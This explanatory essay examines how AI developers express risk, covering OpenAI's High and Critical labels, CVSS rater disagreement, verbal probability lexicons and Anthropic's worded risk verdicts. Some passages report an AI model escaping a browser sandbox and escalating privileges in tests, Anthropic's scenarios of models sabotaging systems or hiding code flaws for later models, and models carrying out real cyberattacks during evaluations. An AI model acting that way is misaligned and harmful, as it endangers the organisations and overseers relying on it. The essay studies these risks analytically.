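The "High" category for GPT-5.3-Codex covers biology results that were still mixed. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert's 22% on a virology troubleshooting test.

In February, OpenAI applied High as soon as it couldn't rule that level out. With Astra, however, it announced its doubt in August but did not apply Critical until September, when it had more evidence. By then Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have come across those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web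 pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on all this evidence, which includes demonstrations of a kind that the High rating in February lacked.

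News reports also confused capability with risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated Astra's capability, and believed its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. But OpenAI invites this mistake, since its GPT-5.3-Codex card used both "High capability" and "High risk" for the same biology rating.

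Developers may apply the same label at different levels of confidence, and whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose one developer applies a label when it sees a 10% chance that a model meets the criterion, and another waits until it is 90% sure. A customer who mainly wants safeguards in place should prefer the first, more cautious developer. But a researcher who counted that developer's labels to find out how many dangerous models existed would greatly overestimate the number. If the developer labelled ten models at 10% each, only about one would be likely to meet the criterion.

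*Risky Business*, by NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers because OpenAI acted out of caution, before it had proof. The benefit depends on what the label requires the company to do. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical reading of the agent's system card, objects that OpenAI's security standard for the High category is vague and that outsiders have almost no way to disprove a claim to have met it.

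### When most models share a label

A precautionary label is easy to apply and hard to remove, so most new models may eventually have it. Information theory can be used to measure how much a reader would then learn from the label, in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose 90% of leading models are High. A reader who learns that a new model is High has mostly had an expectation confirmed, and gains log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. A reader who learns that it isn't High gains log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, but this happens only one time in ten. The average is

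0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits,

less than half of what the label would carry if the models were evenly divided. At 99% the average falls to 0.08 bits.

Another "High" rating in biology for an OpenAI model adds little information, because ChatGPT agent and the GPT-5 series already had that rating. The company's cybersecurity rating was more informative in 2026, because GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were High, and Astra was Critical.

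Bits measure how surprising a rating is, though, and an unsurprising rating can still trigger a rule. If every model is rated High, every developer with such a rule still has to add the safeguards, but readers can't use the rating to compare models. A developer could help them by adding levels, as Google DeepMind did with its Tracked Capability Levels. A rating would carry 1.58 bits with three equally common levels and 2 bits with four. But each new level adds a boundary with more borderline cases, and the developer needs tests fine enough to tell the levels apart.

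### Grades that depend on other models

Another way to distinguish between models is to grade them against each other. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons that uses relative grades. These depend both on how often a system gives a dangerous answer and on how it compares with a reference, such as other models.

In a hypothetical grading scheme, the reference model gives 20 unsafe answers to every 1,000 dangerous requests, and "good" means about as safe as the reference. A chatbot that also gives 20 is graded "good". Two years later, the testers switch to a newer reference model that gives only 5. The chatbot hasn't changed, but it loses its grade because it now gives four times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If models across the industry had become less safe instead, the chatbot could have become less safe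 too and kept its grade.

The testers could avoid this by never changing the reference. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where it measures a model's help against the tools of 2021. Grades from different years are then comparable, but as models move further from the old reference, more of them get the same grade. Either way, a reader who sees "good" can't tell how many unsafe answers to expect without looking up the reference model's score. That may not matter to a buyer choosing between two chatbots, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether either is safe enough for a school.

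### Would two people choose the same category?

So far, the rater has applied the criterion correctly. Computer security researchers have tested how often people do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is used to rate the severity of software flaws. A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score determines the flaw's label, which is None, Low, Medium, High or, from 9 up, Critical.

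Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate flaws of common types. They split eight flaws into two groups of four and randomly assigned each user one group. They focused on three of the eight CVSS questions, which experts had said often caused arguments: where an attack comes from, whether a user has to do something for it to work, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

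They measured rater agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would give. It is 1 if everyone agrees and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random guesses. For example, if 60% of raters choose one of two answers, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Random choice would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The coefficient is then 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04, so a 60:40 majority counts as almost no agreement.

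| Question | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack on Chrome come through the network? | Yes, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Does the attack on Adobe Acrobat come through the network? | No, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Malicious link to a website: does the user have to act? | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| Malicious code stored on a website: does the user have to act? | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
| Does the damage spread? (five flaws) | No, about 60% each time | 0.04 to 0.08 |

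Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Counted individually, 51 of the 118 ratings changed, or 43%. With a 43% chance of changing each rating, a participant would change at least one of two about 68% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement in CVSS overall, since the researchers picked questions known to be difficult. Some raters also thought CVSS shouldn't cover two of the four flaws in the repeat test. But the flaws were of common types, and the raters had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to Low. About three quarters of the participants still considered CVSS useful, and some valued it as a way to explain severity to customers.

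An AI developer's panel has far more time than the five minutes a CVSS rating typically takes, but its criteria are at least as open to interpretation. For a Critical rating in cybersecurity, for example, a panel may have to decide what counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert tests that OpenAI described for Astra involved a browser and an operating system. One panel might accept these as good evidence for "many" systems because so much else runs on them, while another might want to see attacks on a bank or a power station. A researcher could measure how often panels disagree by giving several of them the same evidence and not letting them confer.

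### Do definitions and training help?

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, already gives raters the obvious remedies: a specification with definitions, a user guide, a document with 29 worked examples, and online training courses.

The study gives this remedy only partial support. The Chrome and Acrobat flaws came from FIRST's worked examples, yet about 30% and 40% of the raters, respectively, disagreed with the official answers. FIRST's examples also cover code stored on a website, where the user counts as acting because they have to visit the page, but 42% of the raters didn't choose that answer. Many had never looked at the guidance, since 30% had never read any of the documentation and only about a quarter used it in their work.

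People who consulted the documents while rating gave more correct answers, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation after Wunder and colleagues adjusted for other differences between raters. The best predictor of a good result was a person's score on seven questions about the documents' contents. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge of the documents made no difference. Neither did attending FIRST's courses, but at most 13 participants had taken any one course, far too few to show that training is useless.

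This was a survey, so perhaps careful people both read manuals and rate more accurately. The researchers also took the correct answers from FIRST's examples, which gives an advantage to anyone who has read them. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers attributed errors more to the questions, especially the one about whether damage spreads, which confused raters even after they had studied the guidance.

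Guidance therefore seems to help when raters have it in front of them and can understand it. An AI developer with a small panel could ensure this more easily than FIRST can with thousands of strangers. But agreement between raters doesn't fix range compression, so even perfectly trained raters would all rank hazard B (12 expected deaths) above hazard A (81).

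## How differently do people understand words such as "unlikely"?

The CVSS raters disagreed even though they had definitions to consult. Readers of a free-text statement usually have no definitions, and much of what they read may be verbal probability expressions, which are words or phrases such as "unlikely", "possible" or "almost certain" that express a chance without a number.

The best-known account of people understanding such words differently comes from American intelligence. In March 1951, an official estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the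 chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

The board members had therefore misunderstood each other before any outsider read the phrase. They had agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the chance of a war. They would have noticed at once if they had had to write down a number.

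Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardise the vocabulary. Their first table had 11 phrases, but they decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. The second had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without modifiers. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. They also said many readers would ignore the definitions, and Kent admitted that was true. The CIA later wrote, in a headnote to his essay, that his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail.

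Kent's evidence is an anecdote about how a few officials understood one phrase. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a companion survey, which found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

### Two fixed lexicons

A fixed lexicon is a published table that assigns a numerical range to each verbal probability expression. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has one for its reports. US intelligence agencies now have one in a policy, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

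| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certainly | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

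The two tables define several of the same words differently. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. At 40%, the analyst would write "unlikely" and the climate scientist "about as likely as not". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that organisations' lexicons vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

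The IPCC's ranges also overlap, unlike those in ICD 203. Anything "very unlikely" in an IPCC report also counts as "unlikely", so an author may call a one-in-a-thousand event "unlikely" under the IPCC's rules. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that a reader can't easily tell whether "likely" means 67–90% or 67–100%. The IPCC means 67–100%, which Wintle and colleagues consider the less intuitive reading.

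The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence for a finding is and how well it agrees. Confidence is therefore about how well founded a finding is, rather than how likely an event is. Someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or low confidence in a claim that something is very unlikely. In the invented case, after testing 40 people for two weeks in the novice trial, the developer might think that the model is unlikely to enable a novice to make a weapon, but also that its evidence for this is thin. Readers would not learn from the word "unlikely" alone that the evidence is thin.

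### Do readers follow the lexicon?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's table on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each person read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

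There were four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table whenever they liked. The other two saw a numerical range next to each term, which was either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it. These were the median best estimates:

| Term | IPCC range | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
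| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers also interpreted the more extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" to mean a much higher one.

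Individual answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" in one statement to mean less than 70%, which, as Budescu and colleagues remark, the scientists can hardly have meant. Age, sex and general attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, several earlier reviews found that individuals use these words consistently but differ substantially from one another, though some studies dispute that individuals are consistent. Each reader's own meaning feels natural, so nothing alerts them that others have a different one.

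Having the table available helped only a little. About 14% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official range when they could open the table, compared with 6% when they couldn't. These figures leave out one phrase that wasn't in the IPCC's guidelines.

The researchers had changed four of the sentences so that "unlikely" and "very unlikely" would appear as often as the positive terms. This produced awkward double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. The wording might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

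The result also held outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study by Budescu and others, which had 25 samples in 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some participants had access to the table, while others saw each term with its range printed beside it. Printing the ranges brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's meaning, helped them tell the terms apart, and made their interpretations more similar across languages.

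Another approach is to change the table to fit the readers. Ho and colleagues calculated the boundaries that best matched American participants' everyday interpretations of four terms, then applied them to British and Australian participants' answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This is a real gain for such a simple change, although most answers still fell outside the ranges.

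### Printing the numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. Their 924 participants, just over half of them from Australia, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the words alone, with a link to the full table, with a pop-up that showed the range when they moved the mouse over the word, or with the range in brackets after the word.

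The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader might think "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the directive defines it as 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15 and together span the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| What the reader saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
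|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little partly because people ignored them. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two of the eight sentences. But even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap reached only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. An AI developer that defined its terms in an appendix could therefore expect many readers to still use their own definitions.

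Brackets worked better here than in the IPCC studies. Wintle and colleagues report that in the multi-country study, consistency with the IPCC's guidelines was 27% with a link to the table and 40% with the range in brackets. They attribute the difference partly to their stricter measure and partly to the IPCC's more confusing table. The form of the numbers may matter too. They cite an experiment in which people were less inclined to drift towards 50% when they saw both ends of a range ("0–33%") rather than one ("less than 33%").

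The order of word and number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, just as they did with "unlikely" alone. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. Readers seem to give the most weight to whichever comes first, so an author who wants them to use the number should put it before the word.

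Giving a numerical range in brackets doesn't remove all the variation. In the Illinois study, the median reader of "very unlikely" answered 17% even though the sentence gave a range below 10%. In Wintle and colleagues' study, people who were better with numbers followed the official ranges more closely, though the link was only moderate. Best estimates also varied more for negative terms than for positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is inconvenient for safety assessments, where writers often want to say that something bad is unlikely.

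### The same word for a worse outcome

People also adjust a word's meaning to the subject, which makes the differences between readers harder to handle. The severity effect is the tendency to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A patient might take "an unlikely side effect" to mean a higher chance if the side effect is blindness than if it is a headache.

One possible reason is that people expect others to soften bad news. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research on politeness in which doctors tell patients that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement. A reader who assumes that an author is being tactful about a disaster can reasonably take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability.

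The effect is hard to isolate in ordinary documents because severe and mild outcomes differ in other ways. Participants in the Illinois study gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about extremely hot nights than in one about a rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vague phrase "most extreme hot nights" was responsible, but acknowledged that a difference in severity could have contributed. For this reason, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies in which people gave numerical estimates, pooled the results for mild and severe outcomes separately.

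If the effect carries over to AI, a developer who writes "unlikely" about both spam and a pandemic will convey a higher probability for the pandemic. People also tend to read low-probability words as closer to 50%, so they would probably overestimate the chance of a catastrophe that an author called very unlikely. They would not necessarily take it more seriously, because the wording also affects what people conclude from a given probability.

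### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

An assessor who thinks there is a 10% probability that a model could help a novice might describe this as "a small chance" or as "unlikely". "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that the model helps, while "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it doesn't. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

Asking people to finish a sentence can show whether a phrase makes them think of reasons why an event might happen or reasons why it might not. If a tennis player has "a chance" of winning, people explain this by her strengths. If her winning is "uncertain", they mention her opponent's. Nearly everyone agrees on the direction of most phrases, including some that express a low probability, such as "a slight possibility". Teigen notes that a few are less clear, such as "a small probability". The word "probability"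 suggests reasons why the event might happen, but "small" also suggests reasons why it might not.

A phrase's direction can change a decision. Teigen and Wibecke Brun told people about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When others read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third said they would. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Among participants who received only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

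A lexicon therefore can't make two phrases interchangeable just by giving them the same range. Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who followed his chart and called it "improbable" would probably sound more negative than intended.

Direction can also reveal how an estimate has changed. People who had raised a probability from 30% to 60% tended to call the outcome "probable", while those who had lowered it from 90% to 60% preferred "not certain". A reader who notices this learns something they could not have learned from "60%" alone. Teigen therefore argues that words are more than poor substitutes for numbers. However, the person giving the estimate may not have meant their wording as advice, and a reader who wants to decide for themselves might prefer the number.

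A word can still influence readers when a number accompanies it. In another study that Teigen describes, people read that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 of 1,000 patients. They found this more worrying when the text called it a "high risk" than when it called it a "low risk".

The word "unlikely" may even lead people to dismiss an event. According to the European guidance, experiments have found that people most often associate "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. An "improbable" exam grade, for example, is one that no student has received, rather than one that a few have. This seems to contradict the Illinois study, where the median reader put "unlikely" at 33%, but participants in that study had to estimate a probability, while those in the other experiments had to pick an outcome that the word would describe. Readers of a safety assessment usually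 do neither. They might give a figure that is much too high if asked, and still come away thinking that the event won't happen.

### Do numbers cost an author credibility?

Authors often avoid numbers because they worry about claiming more precision than they have. In general, people who state probabilities prefer words, while people who receive them prefer numbers. The preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely.

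Numbers can make an author seem more expert because they suggest measurement and calculation, but they have the opposite effect if readers think nobody could have calculated the answer. Teigen cites studies of weather forecasts and climate projections in which people trusted a single predicted value less than a range. Readers might rightly disbelieve a developer that announced a 0.37% chance of disaster, but "between 0.1% and 2%" would show the uncertainty and still prevent a spread of interpretations like Kent's 20 to 80%.

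The way people express doubt can also affect how much others trust them. In one study, people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". The first phrase attributes the doubt to the situation, although both managers might know the same amount. An author who worries about credibility therefore has a reason to attribute doubt to the situation when it comes from a lack of testing, which would leave readers less well informed.

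### Chances below 1%

The lexicons also don't distinguish between very low probabilities, which is a limitation for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything below 1%, NATO's covers everything below 10%, and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%. Suppose an accident would kill 10 million people. At a probability of 0.9%, the expected death toll is 90,000, and at one in a million it is 10. Both risks could be called "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although one is 9,000 times as large as the other. Cox found a similar range compression in risk matrices.

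Most of the evidence on readers doesn't cover the lowest part of the scale. The experiments with sentences from reports concentrated on four terms, the lowest of which was "very unlikely". Wintle and colleagues asked people what "almost no chance" meant on its own, and the answers were higher than the directive's range.

An organisation could define more words for small probabilities, but in medicine people have taken such words to mean much larger ones. Teigen describes a health authority's scale on which a "high" risk is above 1%, a "moderate" one is between 0.01% and 1%, and a "low" one is below 0.01%. Students and doctors took "low risk" to mean 5–10%, which is at least 500 times the scale's upper limit for "low" and would count as "high". In the health review, people put "rare" at 10% on average.

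Ho and colleagues matched a lexicon to people's intuitions, but doing so wouldn't solve this problem. Their participants' ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely" were wider and less extreme than the IPCC's. A table that used those ranges would be easier for the public to understand but would put even more small probabilities into the same category. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for extreme ranges such as 0–1%. They add that people may struggle to tell apart or remember more than seven verbal categories.

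Numbers, then, are likely to distinguish small probabilities better than any list of words, since "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100,000" are equally easy to write. If the evidence can't distinguish the two, an honest author has to give a range that includes both or say that they can't estimate the chance. Kent wanted the word "possible" to be used on its own when the chance can't be estimated. Related phrases such as "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" are no substitute for an estimate. Teigen lists both among the expressions that one intelligence specialist found too indeterminate to be useful.

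### Language models as readers

Many people now read long documents through AI summaries, which may replace one probability word with another or with a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested how 19 models interpret such words in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). They gave each model 11 expressions, one at a time, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They then compared the answers with human averages from an older review of 20 studies.

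The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave matching probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words higher probabilities than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The difference seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the researchers describe this finding as only suggestive.

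The direction of the error depends on whether the model is interpreting the word or using it. A model asked what "unlikely" means in a report will tend to give a higher probability than a typical person would. When a model describes its own estimate as "unlikely", a person will tend to read a lower probability than the model's number.

A rewording can also change the meaning more for people than for models. In the human data, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. Suppose people read "likely" as 68% and "unlikely" as 17%. Then "the filter is likely to fail" means a 68% chance of failure, while "the filter is unlikely to hold" means a 17% chance of holding, or an 83% chance of failure. The gap between the two versions is 15 points for any pair of readings that adds up to 85%, as the human averages do. The models' averages add up to about 96%, so the same swap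 would change the implied chance of failure by only about 4 points. A model that treats the two sentences as nearly equivalent might swap them without indicating that the message had changed.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked it for a matching word, and later asked it what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27 points for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of about 25 points. Larger models within a family usually did better, so the quality of a summary's probability words may depend on which model the reader uses.

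An earlier study with older models had a less favourable result. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on University of Southern California research that compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models on 17 phrases across dozens of scenarios. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases. For example, people read "likely" as a probability of roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often gave about four-fifths. GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than the more capable GPT-4, so greater self-consistency does not guarantee agreement with human readers.

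Context may widen these differences. Petridis and colleagues tested words on their own, but they cite earlier work by Belem and others, who found that models gave an expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the models treated as true. People showed the same bias, but much less strongly. When a model summarises an expert's opinion, its own view of the question could therefore affect how it interprets the expert's "unlikely".

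In both comparisons, models gave numbers rather than summaries, so the results don't show how often a summary misleads readers. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording for each task, and took their human averages from studies done long before today's language models existed. Mayank Kejriwal, who led the Southern California research, suggests that a system should ask what a user means by a vague term or print a numerical range beside it. The system can ask only when its user is the author. When a model summarises a published report for other readers, any range it adds will be a guess unless the report contains a number.

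## What do the written risk verdicts of AI developers leave open?

Anthropic's verdicts on overall risk contain no numbers, so readers have to infer from the wording and context how much danger the company means. The company has issued these verdicts several times since 2025, sometimes on the same danger, so readers can compare its wording over time.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2025 and 2026

The series began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned AI models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

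In February 2026, Anthropic published its first full risk report, which rated four dangers. One was sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. Another was automated research, which could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power. The other two were known chemical or biological weapons and novel ones. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

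In August, Anthropic changed its rating for misalignment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August rating for automated research appears in the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments.

| Date | Danger | Anthropic's rating |
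|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions (pilot report) | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
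| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low |

Neither the February table of ratings nor the overall assessments behind it give a range for any of the verdicts, and even their order is partly a guess. "Very low but not negligible" is presumably higher than plain "very low", but Anthropic never called the risk from automated research negligible. It wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

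The February report uses "low" in two senses. In the table, "low" applies only to novel weapons and ranks above "very low". In the summary below the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low", so the word there includes "very low", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". The chapter on automated research uses both "low" and "very low" for the same risk within a few pages.

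This overlap makes it hard to see whether a rating has changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's post about the security side of the report, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low". That matches February's summary, but it would be a rise from the "very low" in the table.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk "higher than for previous models", which could mean a tenth higher or ten times as high. Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. The February verdict was about catastrophic outcomes and covered innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. The April verdict was about a broader category, "significantly harmful outcomes", but left out honest mistakes, so the two ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

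Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere. In February, it listed signs that its argument about sabotage might no longer apply to a new model, including a score above 60% on a test of subtle malicious action and a fivefold increase in one kind of training. A reader can use these numbers to tell when to stop relying on the verdict, but not to tell how large a risk it describes.

### One verdict taken apart

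The February verdict on sabotage describes the risk of catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible." A reader would need to know exactly which event this refers to before turning it into a number.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It lists eight ways sabotage could lead to such harms. One is hiding security flaws in code for a later model to use. None of the eight is itself a catastrophe, but each could create the conditions for one. Anthropic indicates in a footnote that it has in mind a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

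"The risk" from sabotage could mean the chance that it happens or the amount it adds to the chance of a global catastrophe. Suppose the chance of sabotage is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% without it and 15% with it. The sabotage risk then adds 1% of 5 percentage points, or 0.05 points, to the chance of catastrophe, which is a twentieth of the 1% figure. Anthropic's wording is about outcomes, which favours the smaller figure, but a reader who pictures a model planting hidden flaws will probably think of the larger one.

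"Risk" can also mean the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Anthropic uses this expected harm to choose which dangers to prioritise. In its August report, it states some claims in terms of expected harm, which it calls "low", and others in terms of likelihood, such as "very unlikely".

Whether "very low" refers to expected harm or only to the chance of disaster matters when dangers differ in scale. In February, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake in automated research could be a multiple of that in the other three dangers. Suppose it is five times as much. If automated research and another danger have the same chance of disaster, the expected harm from automated research is five times as large. A rating based on chance alone would treat the two as equal, while one based on expected harm would do so only if the chance for automated research were a fifth as large.

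The rating for novel weapons fits the expected-harm reading better. Anthropic called the whole chain of events leading to an attack with such weapons "highly unlikely" and judged that Opus 4.6 could not give the necessary help. Yet Anthropic gave this danger the highest of the four ratings. The potential damage may explain the high rating, though Anthropic's uncertainty about the danger may also have contributed.

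The verdict doesn't specify the period it covers either. Anthropic writes about what it "currently" believes, but sabotage today might contribute to a disaster years later. If "very low" meant a 1% chance in each six-month period, and the periods were independent, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the 1% covered all the harm that current models would ever cause, the chance would stay at 1%. The pilot report came out on 28 October 2025, but Anthropic focused on the state of risk in early summer and mostly used evidence from before 20 August.

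Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic defines it, is the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices like its own. In February, it said that each of its four ratings applied to both.

If five similar companies each added a risk of 0.2%, the risk across the industry would be about 1%. Both figures might be rated "very low", so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell that one is five times the other. The absolute, industry-wide figure is also hypothetical, because it assumes that the companies are similar. If some competitors take fewer precautions than Anthropic, the real risk is higher. The ratings also leave out the possibility that Anthropic speeds up its competitors, for example by showing that powerful models are profitable.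 Anthropic discusses this separately, as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its conclusion that risks are low.

All four ratings describe the risk that remains with Anthropic's safeguards in place, but some depend on those safeguards much more than others. Anthropic thought its stronger models might already be able to give significant help with known weapons, so that rating relied on filters and security. The ratings for automated research and novel weapons relied on what the models could not yet do, so a more capable model could invalidate them even if every safeguard worked.

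A reader also needs to know whether the rating is a best estimate or an upper bound. "We currently believe" suggests a best estimate, and "not negligible" rules out the very lowest values, but neither phrase shows how much higher the risk might be. Two assessors could share a best estimate of 0.5%, while one thinks the true figure might be as high as 1% and the other 10%. A regulator would have good reason to treat these assessments differently.

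### How doubt turned "very low" into "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" (quoted in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Three of its models had carried out real cyberattacks during tests. But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

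This looks contradictory, but it makes sense if the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its arguments. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they contain a serious flaw. If Anthropic is 99% sure that they are sound, the overall risk is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

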